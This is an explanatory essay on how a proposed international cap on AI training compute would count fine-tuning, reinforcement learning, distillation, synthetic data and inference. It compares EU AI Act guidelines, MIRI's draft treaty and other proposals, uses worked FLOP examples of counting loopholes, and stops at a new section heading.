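# Counting Post-Training Enhancements and Inference Against a Cap on Training Compute

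## Pre-training, post-training, inference and what a cap limits

A cap on training compute is a proposed rule that would forbid training an AI model with more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations. Its supporters want to slow or halt the development of systems that they think could cause a catastrophe. They chose operations as the measure because a regulator can count them before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. No international cap exists. In September 2026, twenty-two political leaders asked UN member states to explore creating an institution that would convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the statement is not binding, does not specify the thresholds, and was not signed by the United States or China. Earlier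 that month, President Trump had rejected a slowdown. Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that the executive who had proposed pacing the industry concedes that a verifiable US-China limit may not be achievable.

Several research groups have drafted agreements with numerical limits. A complication for all of them is that the main training run produces only part of a model's ability. Developers keep improving a model after that run, and users can get better answers from an unchanged model by letting it compute for longer.

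Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares the number of operations to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's speed, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), to the car's speed. A cap on training compute limits the distance. An Nvidia H100, the usual reference chip, performs about 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so one H100 at full speed would need about 32 years to reach 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros). A thousand of them would need less than two weeks.

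### From the first training run to everyday use

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, and training means adjusting them. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, went through every stage that matters here.

In pre-training, the developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. The result is a base model with broad knowledge. The base model for R1 was DeepSeek-V3. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24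 FLOP.

Post-training also changes the parameters, but uses different data. Fine-tuning is further training on a small, chosen dataset. Reinforcement learning from human feedback adjusts the parameters using people's ratings of the model's answers. DeepSeek made V3 into R1 mainly with another kind of reinforcement learning, in which the model repeatedly attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Scher and colleagues estimate that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total. This figure and the one for V3 are both rounded, so the difference between them is a poor measure of the compute used for reinforcement learning, though pre-training clearly took the larger share.

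Post-training used to take much less compute than pre-training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, found that fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training. This is no longer true of every model. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites a report that xAI spent roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for Grok 4.

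A developer or customer can also change the model's surroundings. They can connect the model to a search engine or calculator, word the request so that the model reasons step by step, or wrap the model in a scaffold, which is software that lets it plan, keep notes and retry. Davidson and colleagues group such techniques with fine-tuning as post-training enhancements, and sort them into tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several candidate solutions, and producing better data for fine-tuning. Some of these techniques alter the parameters a little, since a model may need a short round of fine-tuning before it can use a new tool. A better prompt leaves the parameters unchanged but uses extra computation each time the model runs.

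Inference is running the finished model, whose parameters stay fixed. Pistillo and colleagues cite figures of about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and about 3 × 10^11 FLOP for a single inference, which yields one token. Training GPT-3 therefore took as much compute as about a trillion inferences. A model of that size that reasoned for 100,000 tokens before answering a hard question would use about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, a ten-millionth of its training compute. Total inference compute across hundreds of millions of users can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, but that total mostly reflects how many people use the model and is a poor guide to the quality of any one answer.

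Ord distinguishes two kinds of inference, and the distinction blurs the boundary between the stages. Inference-at-deployment serves a user's request. Inference-during-training produces training material, as when reinforcement learning generates thousands of attempts at a problem, or when a developer trains a model on the answers of a slower one that uses more compute (distillation). The chips do the same work in both cases, but only the outputs of inference-during-training are used to update a model's parameters.

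A treaty's definition of "training compute" therefore matters, and Pistillo and colleagues report that no agreed standard exists. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run and leave out test runs and everything done afterwards. The EU's AI Act counts all the compute used to raise a model's capabilities before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. A cap that counted only the final pre-training run would leave out the compute used to turn V3 into R1. The EU's definition would include that compute, but not the compute that users and outside developers used on R1 after release.

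### Why training compute stands in for capability

The case for counting training operations rests on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's loss and the resources that went into it. Loss is how badly the model predicts text it did not see in training. It falls along a power law as compute, parameters and data grow together. The curve is regular enough that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy by fitting it to much smaller models.

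Useful abilities improve less smoothly as compute grows. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of arithmetic during GPT-3's development, when the early, smaller models scored close to zero and performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps are artefacts of all-or-nothing scoring. Either way, a regulator can use a FLOP count to judge roughly which models are likely to be strong overall, but can learn very little from it about any particular skill.

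A developer can also estimate compute before a run, and an inspector can verify it afterwards. Large runs need thousands of specialised chips and cost millions of dollars, so a rule about them affects few firms and no university laboratories. Compute is least reliable as a stand-in for ability in specialised systems. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took very little compute compared with a leading language model. Compute also becomes less reliable over time, because better methods produce more ability from the same number of operations. Pistillo and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that algorithmic progress in language models was equivalent to doubling compute every 8.4 months, with a range of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

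### A cap is stricter than a threshold

Some laws already set thresholds for training compute, but none of them caps it. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties but may still train and sell the model. California's law uses 10^26 FLOP to identify developers who must meet transparency requirements, and President Biden's executive order, since rescinded, used the same number for reporting. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe such thresholds as an initial filter, and Pistillo and colleagues likewise want them only to trigger closer scrutiny.

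A cap bans AI systems trained with more than a set amount of compute, whereas a regulatory threshold only subjects them to regulation. Miotti's 2023 draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, includes both. States would prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP, and regulate those above a Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP. Later drafts keep both thresholds but set the ban at widely different levels. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds four that name a figure above which training is banned outright, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Miotti has proposed both the lowest and the highest of these figures, since *A Narrow Path* (2025), which he co-wrote, sets the ban at 10^27.

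Missing a strong model matters more under a cap that forbids training than under a threshold that triggers obligations. If a strong model falls below the EU's threshold, the EU's AI Office can still designate it based on its capabilities, as Ord points out. Under a bare cap, training compute is the only test, so any model that stays below it is legal. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways a developer could get frontier capabilities without crossing a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing ones, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of inference compute. The code of practice under the EU's Act requires developers of the most advanced models to account for inference compute, so the paper's claim that no existing regime attaches an obligation to inference is slightly too strong. The paper is right, though, that inference never brings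 a model under the law.

Drafters of caps have mostly chosen not to limit inference. Scher and colleagues want people to be able to keep using current AI systems. Proponents of a "hardwired pause" want this too. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, they explain that they would stop production of chips capable of training but allow chips that can only run approved models.

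### Putting the gains in one currency

A better prompt might add ten points on a mathematics test, and a search tool might halve the errors on a quiz. Davidson and colleagues introduced the compute-equivalent gain to compare such improvements with each other and with a bigger training run. To calculate it, researchers train a model as efficiently as possible with compute C, then record its score before and after applying an enhancement. They then estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to reach the new score without the enhancement. The gain is C′ divided by C.

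In their toy example, an enhanced model performs as well as a plain model with five times the training compute, so the gain is 5. Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP solves 40% of a set of problems, or 55% with a search tool. If a plain model needs 5 × 10^24 FLOP of training to solve 55%, the search tool's gain is 5. Most of the real enhancements in their survey had gains above 5.

The gain is always specific to a particular test. More pre-training tends to help with nearly everything, while a calculator helps with arithmetic, so a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make the model five times "bigger" in general. The gain can also vary with the model's scale. For instance, asking a model to reason step by step usually helps large models more than small ones.

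With that currency one can write down everything that contributes to a model's performance as a single product:

*effective compute = training FLOP × algorithmic gain × post-training gain × inference gain*

Training FLOP here means the operations in the main training run. The algorithmic gain covers better architectures, data and training methods, the post-training gain covers everything from fine-tuning to scaffolds, and the inference gain covers longer reasoning or repeated attempts. Each gain is a multiplier relative to a plain reference model, whose gains all equal 1. The inference gain is smaller than the factor by which inference compute increases. In Ord's illustration, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute to perform like one trained with 10^27, so its inference gain is 1,000.

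Similar forms appear in the literature. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests approximating capability by a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute, and a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) builds on a hypothesis of the researchers Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson that inference compute can substitute for training compute and multiply it. Multiplying all four factors is still a simplification because it treats the gains as independent, when they sometimes overlap. For example, a model that has learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length benefits less from a prompt telling it to think step by step.

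A cap limits the first factor and leaves the other three free to grow. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that negotiators choose 10^24 FLOP after looking at what plain models of that size can do, and that existing enhancements multiply effective compute by 5 and longer reasoning multiplies it by 10. Then the strongest legal system has an effective compute of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the negotiators would have needed a cap of 2 × 10^22 to get what they intended. These existing gains are a reason for a one-time reduction in the cap. If the three gains together also triple every year, the cap has to fall threefold every year to hold effective compute steady. Alternatively, the treaty could limit post-training and inference directly and lower the cap each year only to offset algorithmic progress.

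Proposals divide accordingly into four positions:

- A single limit on training compute is enough, provided that the parties lower it as methods improve. Miotti's treaty provides for yearly reviews with this in mind, and Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also build their regime around preventing training runs beyond one critical threshold.
- Post-training needs a limit of its own, below the one on training as a whole, and Scher and colleagues set it at 10^23 FLOP.
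- The agreement should restrict inference as well, for example through a ceiling on processing speed, which the writer Anthony Aguirre sets at 10^20 FLOP/s beside his cap of 10^27 FLOP on training.
- Regulators should test what a model can do when it has a generous inference budget, and rely less on counting operations, an option that Ord raises for laws which at present use training-compute thresholds.

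## The case for one limit on all training compute

A treaty with a single limit would need its parties to agree on one number and one way of counting towards it. It would account for post-training and inference by counting all the training a developer does and setting the limit low enough that a legal model stays safe after later improvement.

### Why one number might be enough

Anyone who knows the size of a planned run can work out its compute in a line of arithmetic. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission will apply the EU's AI Act, give developers two methods. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips (N), the running time in seconds (L), each chip's peak speed in FLOP/s (H) and the share of that speed the run achieves (U):

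*C = N × L × H × U*

One language model in the Commission's examples used 370,000 hours of H100 time. At half of peak speed, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The architecture method needs only the number of parameters (P) and the number of training tokens (D), and works for many language models:

*C ≈ 6 × P × D*

Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. This total reflects both the model's size and the amount of training data, so a regulator can set one threshold instead of two.

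Developers settle these quantities when they reserve chips. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total before pre-training starts, and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate passes 10^25 FLOP. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposes notification when a developer commits resources to pre-training. Under a cap, an inspector could refuse the run at that point, before a dangerous model exists. But the Commission accepts an error of 30% in these estimates, so a developer who honestly estimated 9 × 10^23 FLOP could end up near 1.2 × 10^24. A treaty with a cap of 10^24 would have to specify whether the limit applies to the estimate or to the final total.

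Training compute is also hard to disguise. Heim and Koessler point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a developer using a given method cannot cut compute without making the model worse. The developer could well hold down the model's score on one benchmark without losing much real ability. Companies that rent out computing power can also measure a customer's usage without seeing the model's design or data, which matters if rival states are to check each other.

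The main argument for a single limit is that it restricts the model that every later technique builds on. Heim and Koessler expect post-training enhancements to keep improving, but doubt that they will let a model match one trained with orders of magnitude more pre-training compute. One reason is that some enhancements work better on larger models. If this is right, a cap both weakens the initial model and reduces what those enhancements add to it. They wrote in 2024, before the first reasoning models came out.

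Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, came to a similar view about reasoning models. In the benchmark results he collected, models with more training compute scored higher at any given inference budget, and he concludes that training-compute thresholds remain viable. This only partly supports a single limit. MIRI's draft treaty, which he was assessing, has a separate limit on post-training, and he found it harder to dismiss the worry that developers will use long reasoning to produce training data for the next model.

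Heim and Koessler propose that regulators set the limit by looking at finished systems such as ChatGPT, since those show what a pre-trained model will eventually be able to do. Regulators could then add a safety buffer of about one order of magnitude for enhancements that nobody has invented yet. If systems built on 10^25 FLOP of pre-training were dangerous with today's enhancements, the limit would be 10^24 FLOP. This makes negotiation simpler, because the parties can disagree about tools, prompts and reinforcement learning and still agree on one margin that covers them all.

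However, Heim and Koessler were designing a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and parts of their argument are weaker when applied to a ban. They hold that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should come with higher thresholds, because compute is a crude measure of risk. A ban is the strictest requirement, so this principle calls for a higher limit, while the safety buffer lowers it. A low limit also affects more people. At their assumed rental price, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million, which keeps small developers out of scope, but a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000, which a start-up or a well-funded university laboratory could afford. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, counted fewer than 40 organisations that had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2024. Inspectors could probably keep track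 of that many, but falling chip prices will add to the number.

### What existing rules count

No cap on training compute is in force, so the detailed counting rules that exist come from thresholds such as the EU's. These thresholds only trigger duties, as does the one in California's SB 53. A developer whose model exceeds the EU threshold may even argue that the model is not among the most advanced and should be exempt from the extra duties. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, says in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute that thresholds based directly on capabilities would be preferable, and that compute is a useful proxy until the alternatives mature.

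The EU's threshold may also rise over time, whereas a cap has to fall as methods improve. The AI Act defines the models it is most concerned with by comparison with the most advanced models of the day, and the European Commission expects that standard to change as capabilities increase.

The most important choice is what to count toward the total, and Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They give three reasons. Scaling laws describe pre-training compute, and there is no comparable evidence for a total that includes later stages. Fine-tuning usually used only around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14% in any language model that they knew of. Developers and their customers also fine-tune the same model many times, so regulators would have to measure its compute repeatedly.

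The second reason is weaker now. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, estimates that pre-training made up 90–99% of total training compute when the EU drafted its law. Since then, developers have come to rely on distillation, synthetic data and reinforcement learning for reasoning, all of which can use a lot of compute. If a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, as xAI reportedly did for Grok 4, a cap of 10^24 FLOP on pre-training alone permits a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP in total. Anyone who wants a single limit today has good reason to reject this part of Heim and Koessler's advice and count all training compute.

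The European Commission comes closest to doing so. As a general rule, it wants developers to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Its guidelines spell out several cases:

- **Synthetic data** counts if the data is not publicly accessible, and so does whatever the developer throws away. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 goes into the total.
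- **Merged models** carry their history with them. A developer who combines the parameters of existing models, or starts a new model from old parameters, adds the compute that trained them.
- **Tests and lessons** stay out. Developers need not include safety evaluations, or experiments that only taught their researchers something.
- **Teachers** stay out too. In distillation, the compute used to train the teacher model does not count towards the student's total.

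The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after pre-training starts as part of that model's lifecycle, and expects developers to keep monitoring total training compute after release. Under a cap, this approach would limit the compute used to train a model over its whole lifecycle. A developer who used 9 × 10^23 FLOP on pre-training under a 10^24 cap would have 10^23 FLOP left for all later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on that model.

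Experiments are harder to handle. Denain and Wu describe the final training run as the last step of development, after trial runs at various scales and models that the company never releases. Counting all of that compute would make the total a poor guide to what the finished model can do, but excluding it would give developers an incentive to label as much training as possible as experiments. For example, a developer could train five versions of a model with different settings, keep the best, and call the other four research. Choosing the best of five models improves the result in much the same way as choosing the best of 100 samples, so a treaty that counted discarded samples should probably count discarded versions too.

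Modifications by outside developers are another weak point. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. The Commission chose a relative figure because the same change takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed number would treat large and small models unequally. It concedes that few modifications reach this level today.

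That is sensible for deciding who has to write the documentation, but it would create a loophole in a cap. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and another trains it further with 2.9 × 10^23. The total is about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than a 10^24 cap allows, yet neither company has crossed its own threshold. The count would have to stay with the model's parameters as they pass from one owner to the next.

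### Four gaps and their remedies

Pistillo and Villalobos, whose paper predates the Commission's guidelines, examine ways to make a model more capable without adding to its official compute total. They discuss much the same four methods that *Beyond Training* lists and propose a remedy for each.

Fine-tuning is the simplest. President Biden's executive order did not specify whether it counted. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have included fine-tuning only when the starting model was already above 10^26 FLOP, so a developer could have trained a model to just below the line and continued from there. Pistillo and Villalobos propose that fine-tuning should count once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one round or several. They derive the figure from a scaling law in which a model's loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power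 −0.15. Loss varies by about 1% from chance alone, so they take a 2% fall as the smallest reliable sign of improvement. The compute needed for it is

*0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144*

times the original, or 14.4% more, which they round up to 15%.

The calculation treats fine-tuning as if it were extra pre-training. But well-chosen fine-tuning can achieve much more per operation, and Pistillo and Villalobos mention a method that greatly improved performance on practical tasks with only 0.1–1% of the pre-training compute. Under a cap, a free allowance of 15% would exempt some of a developer's most productive compute. Pistillo and Villalobos want an allowance because regulators could not follow every small modification, and Hugging Face alone hosts more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. A fixed floor would solve the same problem at less risk. MIRI's draft treaty, as Ruiloba Portilla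 describes it, sets one by requiring developers to declare training runs above 10^22 FLOP. Any single undeclared run could then add only about 1% to the compute of a model near the 10^24 cap.

The next gap is model reuse, where a developer uses an old model to help train a new one. Distillation is the best-known form. In reinforcement learning, a new model can also learn from a trained model's demonstrations or start from its earlier results. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that such methods can reduce the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten. They propose a teacher test, which would apply the rules to any student whose teacher is above the threshold, however little compute the student used. They also propose a threshold ten times lower for any model built this way.

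Model expansion means adding new, untrained parameters to a finished model and training the larger version. The larger model learns faster than one of the same size trained from scratch, and Pistillo and Villalobos put the compute saving at 20–76%. They would lower the thresholds accordingly, to roughly a half or a fifth of the standard figure. The Commission's rule on old parameters has since partly addressed this in the EU, because developers can no longer leave out the compute used to train the smaller model. The saving remains, but for a cap it works like any other gain in training efficiency, so the parties could cover it in the general margin without a special rule.

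A single limit handles inference worse than any other gap. Pistillo and Villalobos start from the amount of inference compute that suits a model of a given size, about 10^11 FLOP for one trained with 10^24. If the developer uses much more than that, Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the excess into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. By their rule of thumb, running that model at 10^14 FLOP is equivalent to training it with about 100 times the compute, so it would count as a 10^26 model. But the total would then depend on how people run the model after release, so a regulator could no longer know it in advance. Training compute was chosen mainly because a regulator could. The conversion rate also differs between tasks. Pistillo and Villalobos think that mathematics and coding allow larger savings, and admit that enforcement there would be difficult because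 hundreds of models are big enough to benefit.

A supporter of the single limit would do better to leave inference out of the count and allow for it in the margin. The margin then has to cover the largest useful amount of inference that anyone might run on a legal model, including amounts too expensive for ordinary customers.

### A small model with a large teacher

Distillation shows how much the counting rule can matter. Suppose a treaty caps training at 10^24 FLOP, and a developer uses 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train a model on the outputs of another model that took 10^26 FLOP to train.

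Under the Commission's rules, the teacher's own training does not count, but the compute it uses to write the training data does. Pistillo and Villalobos note that inference compute grows roughly with the square root of training compute, so a teacher of this size needs about 10^12 FLOP per token. Writing 100 billion tokens of worked solutions takes 10^23 FLOP, even if the developer keeps only the best tenth. The student's total is 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the model is legal. If the solutions are publicly accessible, the Commission also leaves out the compute used to write them, because developers may not be able to tell them from other public text. The total then drops to 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

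Either of Pistillo and Villalobos's remedies would make the same model illegal. It would fail the teacher test because its teacher used a hundred times the cap. Under a limit ten times lower for distilled models, it could use only 10^23 FLOP, and it used five times that.

A third option is to add the teacher's training compute to the student's, for a total of about 1.006 × 10^26 FLOP, almost all of it from the teacher. This total would overstate what the student can do, since a small model does not absorb all of its teacher's knowledge. The teacher test gives the same verdict and is not presented as a measurement. Of these rules, only the tenfold reduction is meant to track the student's actual ability.

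Under a cap, the question mostly concerns teachers that already exist. Once a treaty is in force, nobody can legally train a new teacher above the limit, and a teacher below it has limited knowledge to pass on. But developers have already trained models far above 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues want people to be able to keep using current systems. Under the Commission's rules, those systems could all lawfully teach new models that stay below the cap. A single limit therefore needs the teacher test, or something like it, from the treaty's first day. The test would be hard to apply when a developer collects a teacher's answers from the open web, and easier when one company owns both models.

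Even if the count is complete, a single cap counts every operation equally. A developer under a cap of 10^24 operations could spend 95% of them on pre-training and 5% on reinforcement learning, or split them evenly, and would presumably choose whichever split produced the most capable model. The cap therefore has to be low enough to account for the best split anyone will find, which may be one nobody has tried yet.

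## The case for a separate limit on post-training

A separate limit on post-training takes away most of a developer's freedom to choose how to divide its compute. Scher and colleagues on MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the most detailed version of this idea in November 2025. Their draft agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only theirs bans post-training above a stated number of FLOP.

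### Three thresholds

The draft sets three numbers:

- Nobody may carry out a training run of more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may carry out a post-training run of more than 10^23 FLOP.
- Anyone planning a run of more than 10^22 FLOP must report it in advance and get approval.

To get approval, a developer gives its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the agreement. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The run may use only methods on the agency's whitelist. Smaller runs don't need approval.

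Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, including pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Post-training is any training run after a model's pre-training. All training on an AI that existed before the agreement took effect also counts. Without this provision, the owner of an old model could resume its pre-training and use up to ten times as much compute.

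Read literally, these rules limit how a developer can split a new model's compute. A developer could use 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 10^23 for reinforcement learning, but not 5 × 10^23 for each, even though the even split takes less compute in total. Scher and colleagues say in their notes that they meant the lower limit for models created before the agreement, in which case the even split would be legal.

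The definition of pre-training is also a weak point. It covers training that teaches a model general patterns before any adaptation to a particular task, and it can include reinforcement learning. A developer who mixed general reinforcement learning into pre-training from the start could argue that only the 10^24 limit applies. The inspectors could refuse to approve such a run, but they would have to rely on their own judgement because the text does not settle whether it all counts as pre-training.

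Chips can store numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and they process shorter numbers faster. Another rule requires developers to report the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Suppose the conversion is proportional to the number of bits, as in the draft's measure of chip performance. A run of 10^23 operations at 8 bits is then equivalent to 5 × 10^22 at 16 bits, but the developer must still report 10^23. At 32 bits, the same number of operations counts as 2 × 10^23 and exceeds the post-training limit. A developer therefore cannot reduce its reported total by using numbers shorter than 16 bits.

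The coalition can also change the thresholds quickly. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement puts scheduled review conferences three years apart, which would be too slow if somebody found a much better way to post-train old models. The agency's Director-General can therefore change a threshold immediately when waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council's first members are the United States and China, and each has a veto, so if either objected to an emergency reduction, the limit would go back up. Negotiators worried about sudden gains might prefer that a reduction stay in force until both governments agree to reverse it.

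### Models that already exist

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues. About 30 of these had passed 10^25, starting with GPT-4. Developers have published the parameters of many of the models above 10^24, so there are copies all over the world. A ban on new training runs would not affect these models, and Scher and colleagues think nobody could stop people from using them. They think governments could prevent large modifications, however, and this is their reason for the post-training limit.

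The two simpler ways of treating old models both have serious drawbacks. A treaty could count compute over a model's whole lifecycle, as the European Commission does, but all of these models would then already be above the cap, so a hospital could not legally fine-tune one on its own records. It could instead ignore past compute and apply the 10^24 cap to each new run, but a developer could then add 10^24 FLOP of training to one of the world's strongest models. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training would allow the hospital's fine-tuning and cut what the developer could add by nine-tenths.

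In the first years of an agreement, the post-training limit could matter more than the cap. A new model could legally use at most a hundredth of the training compute of an existing 10^26 model. Unless training methods had improved a great deal, a developer who wanted the most capable system the agreement allowed would probably modify the existing model.

The limit is tighter for larger models. It equals about 3% of the compute that DeepSeek used to train V3, 1% of a 10^25 run and 0.1% of a 10^26 run. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, so the owner of a 10^25 model could legally use most of the enhancements they surveyed. For a 10^26 model, the limit is at the bottom of the 0.1–1% range that Pistillo and Villalobos give for one very productive method.

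A fixed limit of 10^23 FLOP still allows substantial post-training, even for a large model. By the Commission's formula, it is enough to train a model with 500 billion parameters on about 33 billion tokens. But it would prevent reinforcement learning on the scale that xAI reportedly used for Grok 4. A developer who used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training a 10^26 FLOP model would exceed the limit by a factor of a thousand. So the limit would mostly stop compute-intensive post-training, and the parties would still have to allow for post-training that uses little compute when they choose the cap.

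### What the wording leaves out

Some of the draft's definitions would let a developer do more post-training than the limit suggests.

Synthetic data is one example. A training run is a process that optimises parameters, so the compute a developer uses to generate data beforehand does not seem to count. The compute used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning probably does, since it is part of that process. Suppose a developer has an old model with 500 billion parameters write 100 billion tokens of worked solutions, then trains it on the best 10 billion. Generating a token with this model takes about 10^12 FLOP, and training on one takes about three times as much. The developer uses about 10^23 FLOP to write the solutions and 3 × 10^22 to train on them. The total is 30% above the limit of 10^23 FLOP, but the training run alone uses less than a third of the limit. The Commission's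 rules would normally count both the generation and the training.

Inspectors would have some control over this, because the run is above 10^22 FLOP and the developer would have to show them the data. If the developer trained on only 3 billion tokens, the run would take 9 × 10^21 FLOP and nobody would check it. Article IV, which sets the limits on training, also has no equivalent of Pistillo and Villalobos's teacher test for new models that learn from old ones.

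The draft also has no rule for adding successive runs together, so a developer could post-train an old model with 9 × 10^22 FLOP and later do the same again. American or Chinese inspectors could refuse the second run. They would have less control under *Article IV*, a version on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This version uses the same three numbers, but a run is approved if the agency neither responds nor asks for more time within thirty days.

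Neither version has any such check below 10^22 FLOP. A developer could do a hundred runs of 9.9 × 10^21 FLOP, almost 10^24 in total, without having to report any of them. The draft's ban on large unmonitored clusters would only slow this down, since the largest unmonitored cluster it allows, with 16 H100s, could do 10^23 FLOP of training in about ten weeks.

A cumulative limit would be better. The count for each existing model could start at zero on the day the agreement took effect and include all later training on that model. This limit would work well for a company that keeps its parameters private. It would be much harder to apply to models with public parameters, because many people can modify separate copies and then merge the results.

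Prompts and scaffolds do not count towards any of the limits, since they leave the parameters unchanged. It is less clear whether the agreement would restrict research on them. The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models includes post-training but excludes anything that does not change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting. The article on research also refers to methods for training AI systems. But in their notes on that article, Scher and colleagues say the ban would also need to cover better algorithms for inference. A researcher who found a better way to choose among a model's answers could not tell from the text whether publishing it was legal.

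There are practical reasons to leave prompting out, since anyone can write a prompt and a chip does the same kind of work whether the prompt is good or bad. But old models would then keep improving through better tools, prompts and scaffolds after the agreement took effect, and the three thresholds would not offset this.

### Why the draft also bans research

A limit on post-training compute does not stop developers from achieving more with the same compute as their methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. If post-training improved at that rate, 10^23 FLOP would achieve as much after five years as 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP does now.

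The coalition could respond by cutting the limit by two-thirds every year. After five years it would be about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, an amount 16 H100s could perform in around seven hours. Scher and colleagues expect that governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which they consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They would rather stop the research that makes the reductions necessary.

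Another argument for a separate limit is that advances can be sudden. One estimate is that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. An innovation that made much better use of fine-tuning or inference could come with little warning. It would also spread faster than an advance in pre-training, because anyone with a copy of an old model could use a better fine-tuning method straight away, whereas a developer has to train a new model to benefit from better pre-training.

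The draft therefore restricts research that would significantly improve the training of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute it needs. It also restricts research on training across scattered facilities, better AI chips and better ways to make them. An office within the agency would classify each kind of restricted research as either banned or controlled, meaning that governments monitor it. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. Scher and colleagues cite the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent because it made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private researchers produced it.

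Enforcement would depend on knowing who the researchers are. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that probably hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview them, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This seems workable for research that needs thousands of chips, but less so for post-training, where a few people could test new methods on a public model with very little compute. Barnett, a co-author of the draft, adds in *The Closing Window* (2026) that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

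The whitelist is a second line of defence, because it keeps new methods out of any run above 10^22 FLOP. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes two gambles the team is making. The first is that nobody can train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the methods that exist when the agreement starts. The second is that nobody can do it with 10^22 FLOP using methods developed illegally afterwards. The second gamble is riskier for old models, because a developer could use an illegal method and 10^22 FLOP to improve a model already trained with 10^26 FLOP.

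### Whether the limits are too strict

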